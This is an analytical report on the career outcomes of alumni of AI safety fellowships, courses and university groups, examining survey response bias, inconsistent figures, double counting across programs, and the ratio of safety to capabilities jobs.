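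People who answer only after a long delay often resemble those who never answer, so the late respondents offer a clue about the non-respondents. Two of the late respondents worked on capabilities, but MATS said only that there were "several" others, so their share is unclear. It would be 20% if ten alumni answered late, as in the fourth row, or about 7% if thirty did, somewhat below the third row.

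Even if the 72 respondents had been a random sample of the 157, finding one capabilities worker among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to nine in the whole group, or about 6%.

A realistic estimate is therefore that about 55% to 80% of alumni from these early cohorts worked on alignment and 2% to 12% on capabilities. These ranges depend on a judgment about who skips surveys, and different assumptions about the non-respondents could change them. But even at the pessimistic end, several alumni worked on alignment for each one who worked on capabilities.

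### One cohort, five months later

MATS's most informative report covers the fewest people. It is about an extension that MATS calls cohort 5.1, which 36 fellows took part in from April to July 2024. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| PhD | 22% |
| No job yet | 17% |
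| Technical safety organization | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% |

The published categories don't cover everyone. One person had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organization, and one respondent had joined a frontier lab in a non-safety technical role. Overall, 61% were working on AI safety full time and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

Most of the cohort had wanted to work at a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and did, although several tried. At the end of the extension, at least 60% of those surveyed worried that they lacked the technical skills and experience for such jobs, since top labs often asked for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering. Many also worried about visas.

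This report is more useful than the 2024 survey because it gives a date, counts people without work, compares what fellows wanted with what they got, and distinguishes safety jobs at labs from other lab jobs. MATS considers the three alumni's unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program, and few programs publish anything so unflattering.

The sample is still tiny, and half of the 36-person cohort did not respond. The cohort's unemployment rate could be anywhere from 8%, if only the three respondents without jobs were unemployed, to 58%, if every non-respondent was too. The report's figures are also inconsistent in places. It lists 6% at technical safety organizations, but its section on career transitions lists about 17% at "established orgs". The larger figure may include jobs in industry and at the lab, which would explain the difference.

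The fellowship wasn't an efficient route to lab safety teams for this cohort. That may have changed, because labs have since hired many people and some now run their own fellowships.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. Around that time, it advertised that it had trained more than 450 researchers. If it sent the survey to all of them, about 27% replied, well below the 46% response rate in 2024.

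MATS's analysis of the answers breaks down 106 of the respondents by their most recent cohort, starting with cohort 4.0. Adding up the cohorts gives 101 people (95%) at an "AI safety org" and 86 (81%) at a "frontier lab". These employer columns overlap, and at least 81 people must be in both.

The frontier lab column doesn't look like a count of current employers, although the analysis describes the columns as self-reported types of current employer. Some overlap between columns would be reasonable, because the analysis doesn't say that people could choose only one type, and an alignment researcher at Anthropic might well count the company as both a safety organization and a frontier lab.

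The newest cohort, 8.1, is the best evidence, since all 18 of its respondents are in that column. MATS gives its extensions numbers ending in .1, and 8.1 was the extension of the summer 2025 program. In its call for applications to the next program, MATS reported that 75 of that summer's 98 researchers were continuing into a six-month extension. The 8.1 respondents had at most just begun their extension when MATS sent the survey, so they can't all have had jobs at frontier labs. Even if they had named their mentor's employer instead of their own, the count would still be far too high, since only about three in ten MATS mentors work at labs.

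The pattern across cohorts is also backwards. Older cohorts have had more time to find jobs, so they should have a larger share of alumni at labs than a cohort still in training, but the share is 50% for cohort 5.0 and 100% for 8.1. The publication column looks much more believable. Its figures are high for most of the older cohorts and fall to 33% for 8.1, as expected when papers take months to write. The overall average of 64% is close to the 68% who had published alignment research in the 2024 survey.

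In December 2024, MATS knew of one person among 18 from cohort 5.1 who had joined a frontier lab. In the 2025 analysis, all four respondents from that cohort are in the frontier lab column. Together with the other two problems, this makes it more likely that the column measures something else, although four people could have found lab jobs in the meantime.

The written conclusions don't match the table either. They give the share of respondents at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the share is at least 83% for every cohort in the table. Either the text describes a different version of the data or someone wrote it without checking the table.

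### How such errors arise

The analysis is one of 31 that MATS produced to improve how it selects fellows. An overview from MATS (2026), dated May 10, 2026, names no author. It is mainly about applications, and the alumni survey is a small part, which may be why nobody caught the problem.

The overview mentions a bug that shows how easily this can happen. Pandas, the software library used to handle the tables of data, stored some values as a type that the code didn't expect. If nobody had noticed, several columns about applicants would have come out empty without any error message. The bug was fixed, and automatic tests were added to stop it from returning.

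A similar mistake could count people in a column where they don't belong. If the survey stores answers as "Yes" and "No" and the code checks only whether a cell contains text, both answers count as yes, and only people who left the question blank count as no. There is no evidence that this happened to the frontier lab column, but it would produce the same pattern of high percentages everywhere, unrelated to how long ago people finished.

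The analysis also treats a missing answer as a "no", so an alumnus who skipped the funding question counts as having received none. The funding and publication shares could therefore be too low for the people who took part, even though successful alumni were more likely to take part.

MATS advises treating the survey results as an upper limit on its impact, because alumni chose whether to answer and those who did were probably more engaged and successful. The warning is sensible, but the results are not a strict upper limit, because missing answers count as "no". For bad outcomes such as unemployment, the same bias towards successful alumni would make the figures too low.

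The 81% and 95% figures come from the same unreliable pair of columns, so the 81% is not a reliable estimate of the share of MATS alumni at frontier labs. A critic could easily cite it as one to argue that MATS is a recruiting agency for AI companies, and a supporter could use the 95% to argue that nearly all alumni stay in safety.

### What alumni say they gained

The 2025 analysis also lists how alumni thought MATS had helped them. Its text says that professional connections and a stronger résumé dominate the list, and that alumni mentioned skills less often. Its table has skills in first place:

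| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Part of the claim could still hold if résumés, connections and references are counted together, since all three help other people notice or trust a candidate. Alumni named these three 75 times in total, against 32 for skills. But one person could presumably name several benefits, so the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. Splitting one idea into three options also gives it more chances to be chosen.

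The order in the 2024 survey is the same as in the table. When asked how the program had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% of alumni mentioned skills and 38% mentioned what MATS calls "legible career capital", achievements that an employer can easily recognize. Only 8% said that MATS hadn't contributed to their progress. Neither survey can show whether skills or credentials did more to get alumni hired, since alumni rarely learn why an employer chose them.

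In 2024, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Mentors were least useful when they had little time or experience, and the most useful ones included several safety researchers at labs. Alumni also made lasting contacts, with 63% meeting a research collaborator and 54% meeting a mentor or adviser. But 15% made none of the connections MATS asked about, and 39% said they would still benefit from job recommendations.

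Some alumni reported downsides. One alumnus thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

A newer figure suggests that capabilities work is much more common among MATS alumni than the 2024 survey indicated. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in March 2026, one reader used the survey's percentages to calculate that MATS sends about three people into capabilities for every 100 in safety, excluding independent researchers. Another commenter, who wrote of "our alumni" and so presumably speaks for MATS, said that its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities.

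That is 12.5 capabilities workers for every 100 safety workers, about four times the first reader's estimate. Capabilities workers make up 11% of the two groups combined.

The 11% is a share of alumni in safety or capabilities roles, and leaves out everyone else. Converting it to a share of all alumni requires knowing how many work in safety. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If the ratio uses the same definition of safety work, about 10% of alumni are in capabilities and another 10% do something else. If it covers only people with employers, and so excludes independent researchers, the safety group is smaller. With 49% of alumni in safety jobs, as in the 2024 survey, about 6% would be in capabilities.

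The comment gives no cohorts, definitions or counts, so it isn't possible to choose between these readings. Applied to the 446 alumni MATS had at the start of 2026, the readings imply that roughly 27 to 45 people were in capabilities roles.

The new ratio could differ from the 2024 survey's even if alumni haven't changed course since then. It lies between the third and fourth rows of the table of non-respondents. If 60% of those who didn't answer the survey were in alignment and about 15% were in capabilities, the ratio for all 157 alumni would already have been 8 to 1. Career data that MATS gathered from public profiles would include many of those people, which is a good reason to trust the later ratio more than the survey.

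Other explanations are possible. Later cohorts may contain more people who go into capabilities, and earlier alumni may have changed jobs. MATS may also have changed how it classifies alumni's jobs. Respondents in 2024 chose their own labels, and someone on a pretraining team who cares about safety might have ticked "alignment/control". A MATS employee sorting the same job from a public profile might call it capabilities.

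Sorting alumni jobs into safety and capabilities work is especially hard for an organization whose leader doubts that the two are separate. Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He could still tell a pretraining team from an interpretability team, but the ratio also depends on how MATS classifies jobs in between, such as post-training, and product engineers at labs, who could count as capabilities workers or as neither. MATS hasn't explained its rule for these cases.

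Despite these gaps, 8 to 1 is the best available figure for MATS as a whole. It is less flattering than the figure MATS published in 2024, apparently comes from someone inside the organization, and fits the old survey's results after a reasonable allowance for non-response.

### Lab safety teams or independent organizations?

In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of those who graduated before that year worked on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Three of the eight named are frontier labs, one is a government institute, and four are independent organizations. None of these figures shows how alumni in safety divide between labs and other employers, which a funder would most want to know. The 200 or more alumni could be spread evenly across these organizations, or most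 of them could work at Anthropic.

The 2026 version of the claim is even vaguer. On its home page, MATS says 80% of alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. It no longer limits this to people who graduated before 2025, and it doesn't say whether current trainees count. It also names 24 organizations that have hired alumni, four of which (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI) are large AI companies, along with five academic groups. The list doesn't show how many people each one hired, so the large number of small nonprofits on it is weak evidence that most alumni go to them.

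MATS probably knows where its alumni work. It said in 2024 that it was researching each alumnus's employer, and someone must have sorted their jobs to produce the 8 to 1 ratio. Kidd also told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that MATS consults its expert advisers about which organizations matter and uses placements at organizations as one imperfect measure of its success, which would be hard to do without knowing who works where.

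Of the 56 alumni who said in 2024 that they worked on alignment, 21 were independent researchers, so at most 35 (63%) could have been at labs. The real share was almost certainly lower, because survey respondents also included someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and several founders of new organizations. MATS also reports that 10% of pre-2025 alumni co-founded safety or security start-ups that are still active. Together with the results for cohort 5.1, these figures suggest that many alumni of MATS's early cohorts went into independent work, probably more than joined lab safety teams.

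It is harder to say what that independent work led to. Some members of cohort 5.1 were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, and a lab may have hired them later. MATS profiles Johannes Treutlein and Thomas Larsen, alumni of the same summer cohort, on its home page. Treutlein finished the program in 2022, began a PhD at Berkeley and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024. Larsen went to MIRI, founded the Center for AI Policy and now works at the AI Futures Project. A survey in early 2023 would have counted both as outside the labs.

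## What is known about other fellowships and courses

MATS has data only on its own alumni. The broadest evidence on other programs is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an outside analysis of the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. Some of them had not yet finished.

### The 647 profiles

Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. He included MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, the research programs Apart Labs and PIBBSS, and the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He also included Talos Network and Tarbell, which work in policy and journalism and focus more on placing people in jobs. MATS supplied a third of the profiles and IAPS only 12, so the averages mostly reflect the larger programs.

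He found alumni through LinkedIn and estimates that he reached between a third and half of them. For MATS, he found 218 people, about half of the 446 alumni the program claimed. But alumni who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't. Someone who has left the field has little reason to mention it, while a well-known safety researcher may remove it to avoid messages from strangers. A reader who raised both possibilities thought the first was more likely. If so, the data overstate the share of alumni who stay in AI safety.

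Clay estimated that about 80% of the fellows work in AI safety, and that most of those work for nonprofits. He produced these figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data. He said he decided who counted by his own judgment, without a formal definition. It is also unclear whether he counted people still on a fellowship as working in AI safety at a nonprofit. If he did, both figures would be too high.

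The nonprofit figure is rough, but it helps to answer whether fellowships mainly supply labs. If most of the 80% who work in safety are at nonprofits, then nonprofits employ more than 40% of everyone in the dataset. That leaves less than 40% for lab safety teams, governments, universities and safety companies combined. Nonprofits would therefore employ more of the fellows than lab safety teams do, unless Clay's sorting was badly wrong.

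### Fellows who do another fellowship

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset, 72 did one after it, and a few did both. The other fellowship could be outside the nine, since Clay's data also include moves to and from SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
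|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

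People tend to do ERA before other fellowships and MATS after them. Seventeen ERA fellows went on to another fellowship and eight had done one before, while 15 MATS fellows went on to another and 33 had done one before. Clay found the ERA result surprising because he considers ERA about as prestigious and competitive as most of the other fellowships. A funder who checks on both programs' alumni at a single point in time will therefore find more ERA alumni than MATS alumni in further training.

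The shares for earlier programs are probably too low. Clay suspects that people leave less competitive programs off LinkedIn once they have something better to list. ERA's descriptions of its fellows are consistent with this. According to *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, for example, Lily Li has a doctorate in theoretical computer science and had done SPAR and ARENA before ERA.

The moves between programs form two clusters, one technical and one in governance. In the technical cluster, Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. In the governance cluster, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos, although it contributed only about half as many profiles as MATS. The strongest connection between the clusters was between MATS and ERA, with six links, counting moves in both directions.

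Some of these counts don't match the table. Only four of the 12 people listed under IAPS had done another fellowship, yet Clay counted nine links between IAPS and GovAI. He probably listed some people who did both fellowships only under GovAI. The table is therefore a fair guide to how common repeat fellowships are, but not a full list of any fellowship's alumni.

Clay doubts it is efficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. Several readers disagreed. One compared the practice to students doing internships at several companies, and reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Another saw a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. On that view, a second fellowship serves the same purpose as an extension, and extensions are routine. Pivotal, which runs nine-week placements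 in London, accepted about 90% of extension requests from a recent cohort.

Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, so someone doing a second fellowship there takes a place that many newcomers wanted. Another reader wondered how many people apply again mainly for the money and would do just as well with a grant.

### One career, several successes

Adding up the alumni totals of different fellowships counts some people more than once. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people did more than one fellowship, so the combined total would be at least 786, 21% more than the actual number of people.

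Success rates can rise too, because people who do two fellowships are probably more likely to stay in the field. For example, two programs might each have 100 alumni, including 20 people who did both and now work in AI safety. If 48 of the other 80 in each program also work in AI safety, each can truthfully report a success rate of 68%. Their combined total of 136 successes counts 20 people twice. Only 180 people took part, and 116 of them, or 64%, work in the field.

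Another kind of double counting occurs when a program counts its fellows' entry to another program as a result. In a 2025 call for applications, Pivotal listed fellowships at MATS, IAPS and GovAI among its recent fellows' next steps. A year later, its list included Anthropic's fellowship. These are real achievements, given how few applicants get in, but they should be counted as further training. If the same person later gets a job, the second program will report that as well.

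Two programmes can count the same person as a success. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI. According to a profile higher up, Dennis was a research scholar there, a one-year visiting position, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. GovAI names Microsoft among the places its scholars went in 2025. ERA can therefore count the year at GovAI as a success, and GovAI can count the job at Microsoft.

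### How many work at frontier labs

One reader told Clay that the biggest unanswered question was how many alumni work for frontier labs, at which labs and in which roles. Clay replied that he had estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. He offered to look again if the details mattered.

The 4.5% estimate is useful because it covers nine programs, comes from someone outside them, and includes the group that worries critics most. But it leaves out everyone on a lab safety team, so the total share of fellows who work at labs could be 10% or 30% without changing the estimate.

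The estimate could overstate the share of alumni who do capabilities work, since the 30 people could include lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. On the other hand, it leaves out smaller AI companies, where a few alumni may do capabilities work.

The missing alumni could change the figure more than any of this. If Clay found half of all alumni, and the rest were twice as likely to have a non-safety job at a lab, the true share would be just under 7%. If he found only a third, it would be 7.5%. So even with a strong bias, alumni in these jobs would still be a small minority, though there could be dozens more of them.

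Clay's estimate also looks compatible with the ratio of eight safety workers to one capabilities worker among MATS alumni, which implied that roughly 6% to 10% of alumni do capabilities work. If the same share of the MATS alumni in Clay's dataset had non-safety jobs at labs, they would account for 13 to 22 of the 30 people, and about 2% to 4% of the other eight programs' alumni would have such jobs. This is only a rough check because the two measures don't cover quite the same jobs, but it suggests that MATS sends a larger share of its alumni into them than the average fellowship does.

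### What the programs report

Most programs publish less about their alumni than Clay did. Their claims range from a list of employers to a percentage, and each program defines success differently.

GovAI uses one of the stricter measures of success. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, which include AI safety work outside governance. A fellow who becomes an alignment researcher therefore lowers GovAI's success rate. GovAI measures each cohort at the same point after the fellowship, so cohorts can be compared.

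But the report doesn't give the number of alumni behind the 60%. It also gives two figures for the 2025 intake, 81 seasonal fellows in one place and 74 in the director's introduction. GovAI names Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers of its 2025 graduates but doesn't say how many joined each. It has since built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it could probably work out those numbers. Its reports on single cohorts come out too early to include them. For example, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), published about two months after the fellowship ended, describes what fellows worked on, not where they went next.

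LASR Labs reports a higher rate but counts more outcomes toward it. It told applicants for its winter 2027 program that 90% of earlier alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That wording would include someone who took a six-month contract and then left the field. It could also include doctoral students, since LASR says many alumni do safety research in their PhDs. LASR doesn't say how many alumni the 90% is based on, or whether it knows what happened to all of them.

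Pivotal reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts but no placement rate, only a list of places where some of them went, including Google DeepMind. It also reports that fellows rate the program 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. The same caution applies to ARENA's enjoyment scores, which averaged 9.7 out of 10 in January and February 2026 and 8.8 in the next session, and which don't show whether participants found jobs.

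ARENA judges itself by four criteria, one of which is faster career moves. In one earlier cohort of 33 people, four moved straight into AI safety roles, 24 were looking for one more actively than before, and two had become less inclined to work in the field. Someone from ARENA argued that this loss of interest isn't a failure, because safety engineering doesn't suit everyone who is able to do it. The four immediate moves, about 12% of the cohort, are also weak evidence of where people end up, because a five-week course can't be expected to produce many job offers by its last day.

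BlueDot Impact followed up after a longer interval than the fellowships did, and it had a baseline, which their figures lack. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers all 342 people offered a place on that year's course. Judging from their applications, 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and put the share at 37%.

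BlueDot looked everyone up, so people couldn't drop out of the count by ignoring a survey. But it looked for signs of work motivated by AI safety, which is a broader category than full-time safety jobs. It also used different evidence for the two percentages, relying on applicants' descriptions of themselves for the first and publicly available information for the second. Someone who works on safety without writing about it online could have been counted as not working on it.

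The figure for ML4Good is similar, with about 150 of some 400 alumni reportedly working in the field. Eight days at ML4Good are unlikely to have had the same effect as a course lasting months. The figures could be similar because both programs attract people who are already considering AI safety, and many of those people go on to do other programs.

| Source | People covered | Result | When | Labs shown separately? |
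|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 647 profiles from nine fellowships | About 80% work in AI safety | One snapshot of all cohorts | Only jobs outside safety teams (4.5%) |
| GovAI | Alumni, number not given | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles | One year after the fellowship | No |
| ERA | 27 chosen from more than 200 | All work on risks from frontier AI | Undated | Employers named, but no overall share |
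| Pivotal | 129 alumni | Some employers named, no rate | Spring 2026 | No |
| LASR Labs | Earlier cohorts, number not given | 90% have gone on to safety or security work | Any time since the program | No |
| ARENA | 33 people in one cohort | 4 moved into AI safety roles | Right after the course | No |
| ML4Good | About 400 alumni | About 150 work in the field | Undated | No |
| BlueDot | 342 people offered places in 2022 | 37% work on AI safety, up from 5% | Later online search | Not in the overall rate |

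These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the programs. LASR's 90% and GovAI's 60% could describe equally successful programs, because a move into technical safety research counts as a success at LASR but not at GovAI, and a short contract may count only at LASR. The gap between fellowships and courses is more believable, because fellowships choose people who are ready for full-time research, while introductory courses accept many who are still deciding whether they are interested. BlueDot, for example, offered places to about three in four applicants.

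A low rate can still mean many people. If 37% of BlueDot's 342 students work on AI safety, that is about 127 people from a single year, nearly as many as have ever completed Pivotal's fellowship.

### Technical and governance programs

If fellows tend to get jobs with people who have seen their work, technical programs would be expected to send more of them to labs. LASR names nine current and former supervisors, four of whom have a link to Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Partner organizations propose some of the projects on GovAI's applied track, which is for non-research work. GovAI gives six examples of past partners, none of which is a frontier lab. They include the UK AI Security Institute, two funders and an Oxford research initiative.

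ERA, which takes both governance and technical fellows, names enough alumni to sort by employer.

| Employer | ERA alumni listed |
|---|---|
| Think tanks, policy research and advocacy groups | 12 |
| Organizations known for technical safety research | 5 |
| Government AI institutes | 4 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 2 |
| A funder, a research center, a magazine and a start-up incubator | 4 |
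| Frontier labs | 0 |

The absence of frontier lab staff among these 27 people is weaker evidence than it looks. ERA selected them because they work on reducing risks from frontier AI, so it would have left out anyone on a pretraining team. It had less reason to leave out people on lab safety teams, so their absence is mildly informative. But the list covers at most 13% of ERA's fellows, and parts of it are out of date. Besides Dennis's entry, Tom Reed's also seems outdated. The list places him at the UK AI Security Institute, while GovAI names a Tom Reed, probably the same person, among its newest research scholars.

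Whether a job counts as reducing risk also depends on who classifies it. ERA's list counts an alumnus at def/acc, a program for safety-minded founders at the incubator Entrepreneur First, as working to reduce risk. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the three people who ticked "capabilities" was working on start-ups at the same incubator.

Governance alumni do join frontier labs, as GovAI's mentions of Google DeepMind and Anthropic show, but their work there is likely to differ from that of technical alumni. GovAI's researchers advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will not accept, and a fellow who has studied those frameworks could help a lab write one. Such a job is often on a policy team, so Clay's method could include it in the 4.5%, along with jobs making models more powerful. A lab job outside the safety team is a reason to ask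 about capabilities work if the fellow came from a technical program, but for governance fellows it more often raises the question of whether policy staff can influence their employer.

Governance programs also recruit people with established careers they could return to. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, then completed a winter fellowship at GovAI and became a senior fellow at IAPS, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. If someone with that background returned to a foreign ministry and led its AI negotiations, the program would have done what its funders hoped, but an analyst who saw only "diplomat" on LinkedIn might record that person as having left the field.

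## Where members of university groups go

University groups publish even less about their alumni than fellowships do. A fellowship selects and pays a few dozen people, and usually knows how to reach them afterwards. A university group may host hundreds of students in a year, and the organizers who knew them have often graduated by the time those students look for jobs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who already work in the field, and is easy to misread.

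### What a club does for its members

Most members start in a reading group. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week group with about ten students and two experienced members at each weekly meeting. Dinner is free, and there is no homework. Students who finish can apply for membership, which gives them computing resources, weekly research discussions and a 24-hour office.

Members also make friends who have the same career plans. Adam Kaufman, who went from Harvard's club to Redwood Research, made most of his close friends in the club. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in AI safety without a community of smart people planning one.

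Retreats introduce students to people who already work in AI safety. The Harvard and MIT groups hold one together every semester. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the groups' organizers in late 2022, describes two retreats with 85 attendees in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Several students at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to work on alignment or in a related field. That enthusiasm may fade after the weekend, but the contacts students make can last longer. Employers like to hire people they know, so meeting a researcher at 19 gives a student an early start.

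Older members also push younger ones to apply for things. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, recalls that students in the Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things" and didn't let him get lost along the way. This encouragement takes almost no effort and may matter more than the readings for someone who doubts they are good enough.

Clubs give their most promising members more attention. The Harvard and MIT organizers introduce the most engaged and technically skilled participants to leading professionals. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group that had an unusually successful year in 2025–26, advises other clubs to look for talent in their reading groups and spend experienced organizers' time on the best people. Many participants stop attending. In autumn 2022, more than 230 people applied to the Harvard and MIT introductory course and about 130 enrolled, but only about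 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote their update. A success rate for that course would depend heavily on which of these three numbers was the denominator.

The organizers also advertised alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less weight on its moral importance. They thought this worked well and recommended it to other clubs, though they still wanted members to think about what advanced AI could do to humanity. The approach probably attracts stronger programmers, but a student who joins for the technical puzzles has less reason to turn down capabilities work such as pretraining, which also offers many of them.

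### From a few clubs to nearly 100

Early advocates of these groups argued that universities are full of talented people who haven't chosen a career, and that in 2022 few of them had heard of AI safety, even among those interested in AI. They added that anyone who knew the basics could run a reading group with a ready-made curriculum. They cited Georgia Tech, where the effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, ran a course for 33 people in spring 2022. About 30 of them had had no previous contact with the group, and about 15 came away planning to work in AI safety.

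Advocates also saw a risk. If students heard mostly about how powerful and profitable AI would become, some might decide to help build it.

In 2022, one organizer counted 16 university groups running substantial AI safety activities, many of them effective altruism clubs. By November, the count had risen to about 30. In the summer of 2023, the Anchorage Daily News reported in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. Open Philanthropy paid many of the student leaders. According to the article, the clubs taught machine learning and helped students find jobs at AI start-ups or safety nonprofits.

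Kairos's Pathfinder program, which took over the funding in 2025, now supports most of this growth. It has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, by Kairos's count, and the network has nearly 100 groups. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal for potential founders, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative reported groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Kairos funds the initiative, whose staff search social media and online communities for students who could start a group, then help them until they can apply to Pathfinder.

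### The 2023 survey

To show that groups work, the Seeding Initiative cites a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. The funder's capacity-building team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and fieldbuilding organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. All worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. The team found them ad hoc, partly through fieldbuilding organizations.

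Respondents named their four most important influences without a list to choose from, so they could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The team then sorted the answers by hand. These are some of the results:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
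| Redwood Research, including its bootcamps | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

University groups came first, and 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. Bergal warns that the sample may be unrepresentative, because finding people through fieldbuilding organizations brings in those who have benefited from fieldbuilding. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of things the funder had paid for. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

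The results also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and had few alumni who could have named it. The table is therefore not evidence that groups help careers more than fellowships do.

Few respondents could have spent long in an AI safety club before the survey, because the clubs were new. The Harvard group began in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* gives the same year for the MIT group, and *The Tree of Life*, an account of Stanford's AI safety group, says effective altruism organizers decided to split it off that spring. Most of the 82 were probably thinking of effective altruism groups, which covered global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Bergal says that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often come to it directly. The survey is decent evidence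 that student communities can shape careers, but weaker evidence that the kind of club Pathfinder funds today can do so.

Even a perfect survey of this type couldn't show where most members go, because it starts from the wrong end. Two shares are easy to confuse:

share of workers who came through a group = workers who came through a group ÷ all workers

share of members who became workers = workers who came through a group ÷ all members

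The survey can't show what share of group members went into the field, because nobody has published the number of people who ever joined a group. Suppose that all 82 former members in the survey had jobs in the field and that no other former members did. If the groups had 1,000 members in those years, about 8% went into the field. If they had 10,000, fewer than 1% did.

The published results also don't separate lab employees from other respondents, so they can't show whether university groups matter more to people at Anthropic or at a think tank. A former group member doing capabilities work would have been unlikely to be sampled unless the team considered the job relevant to catastrophic risk.

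### Three careers that began at Harvard

Three of the nine people in Bergal's collection found peers interested in AI safety at Harvard. As of March 2026, the three were doing different kinds of work.

Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, as a first-year student. Harvard had no formal AI safety club yet, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats, and Wu joined them. He attended a long workshop in California, then a bootcamp on interpretability, which introduced him to the people at Constellation. After older students graduated, he became director of the Harvard group. He worked with the Alignment Research Center and applied to several labs, and several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment. He gives the club much of the credit for getting him into the field, but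 he doesn't say in his account whether it influenced his choice of lab.

Kaufman went from the club to Redwood through MATS, and took time off from his degree to stay there. He thinks he probably got the job because of one conversation with Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, in a hot tub at a club retreat. If Shlegeris had worked at a lab, a conversation like that might have led to a job there instead.

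Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know that anyone worked on making it safe. At Harvard he met people who did, and learned practical machine learning from one of them, Stephen Casper. An invitation to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area led to an offer to help teach Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material, and stayed for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. He then took a semester off for an internship at Redwood, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had offered him a job by the time he graduated, and he now helps decide which technical safety research Coefficient Giving funds.

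Of the five destination categories, Wu fits under lab safety teams, and Kaufman and Nadeau under independent safety work. Redwood helped train all three, since it also ran Wu's bootcamp. People who shared a university and an early employer or teacher still took different career paths, depending partly on whom they met. A funder who wants more or fewer alumni at labs could therefore look at who attends the retreats.

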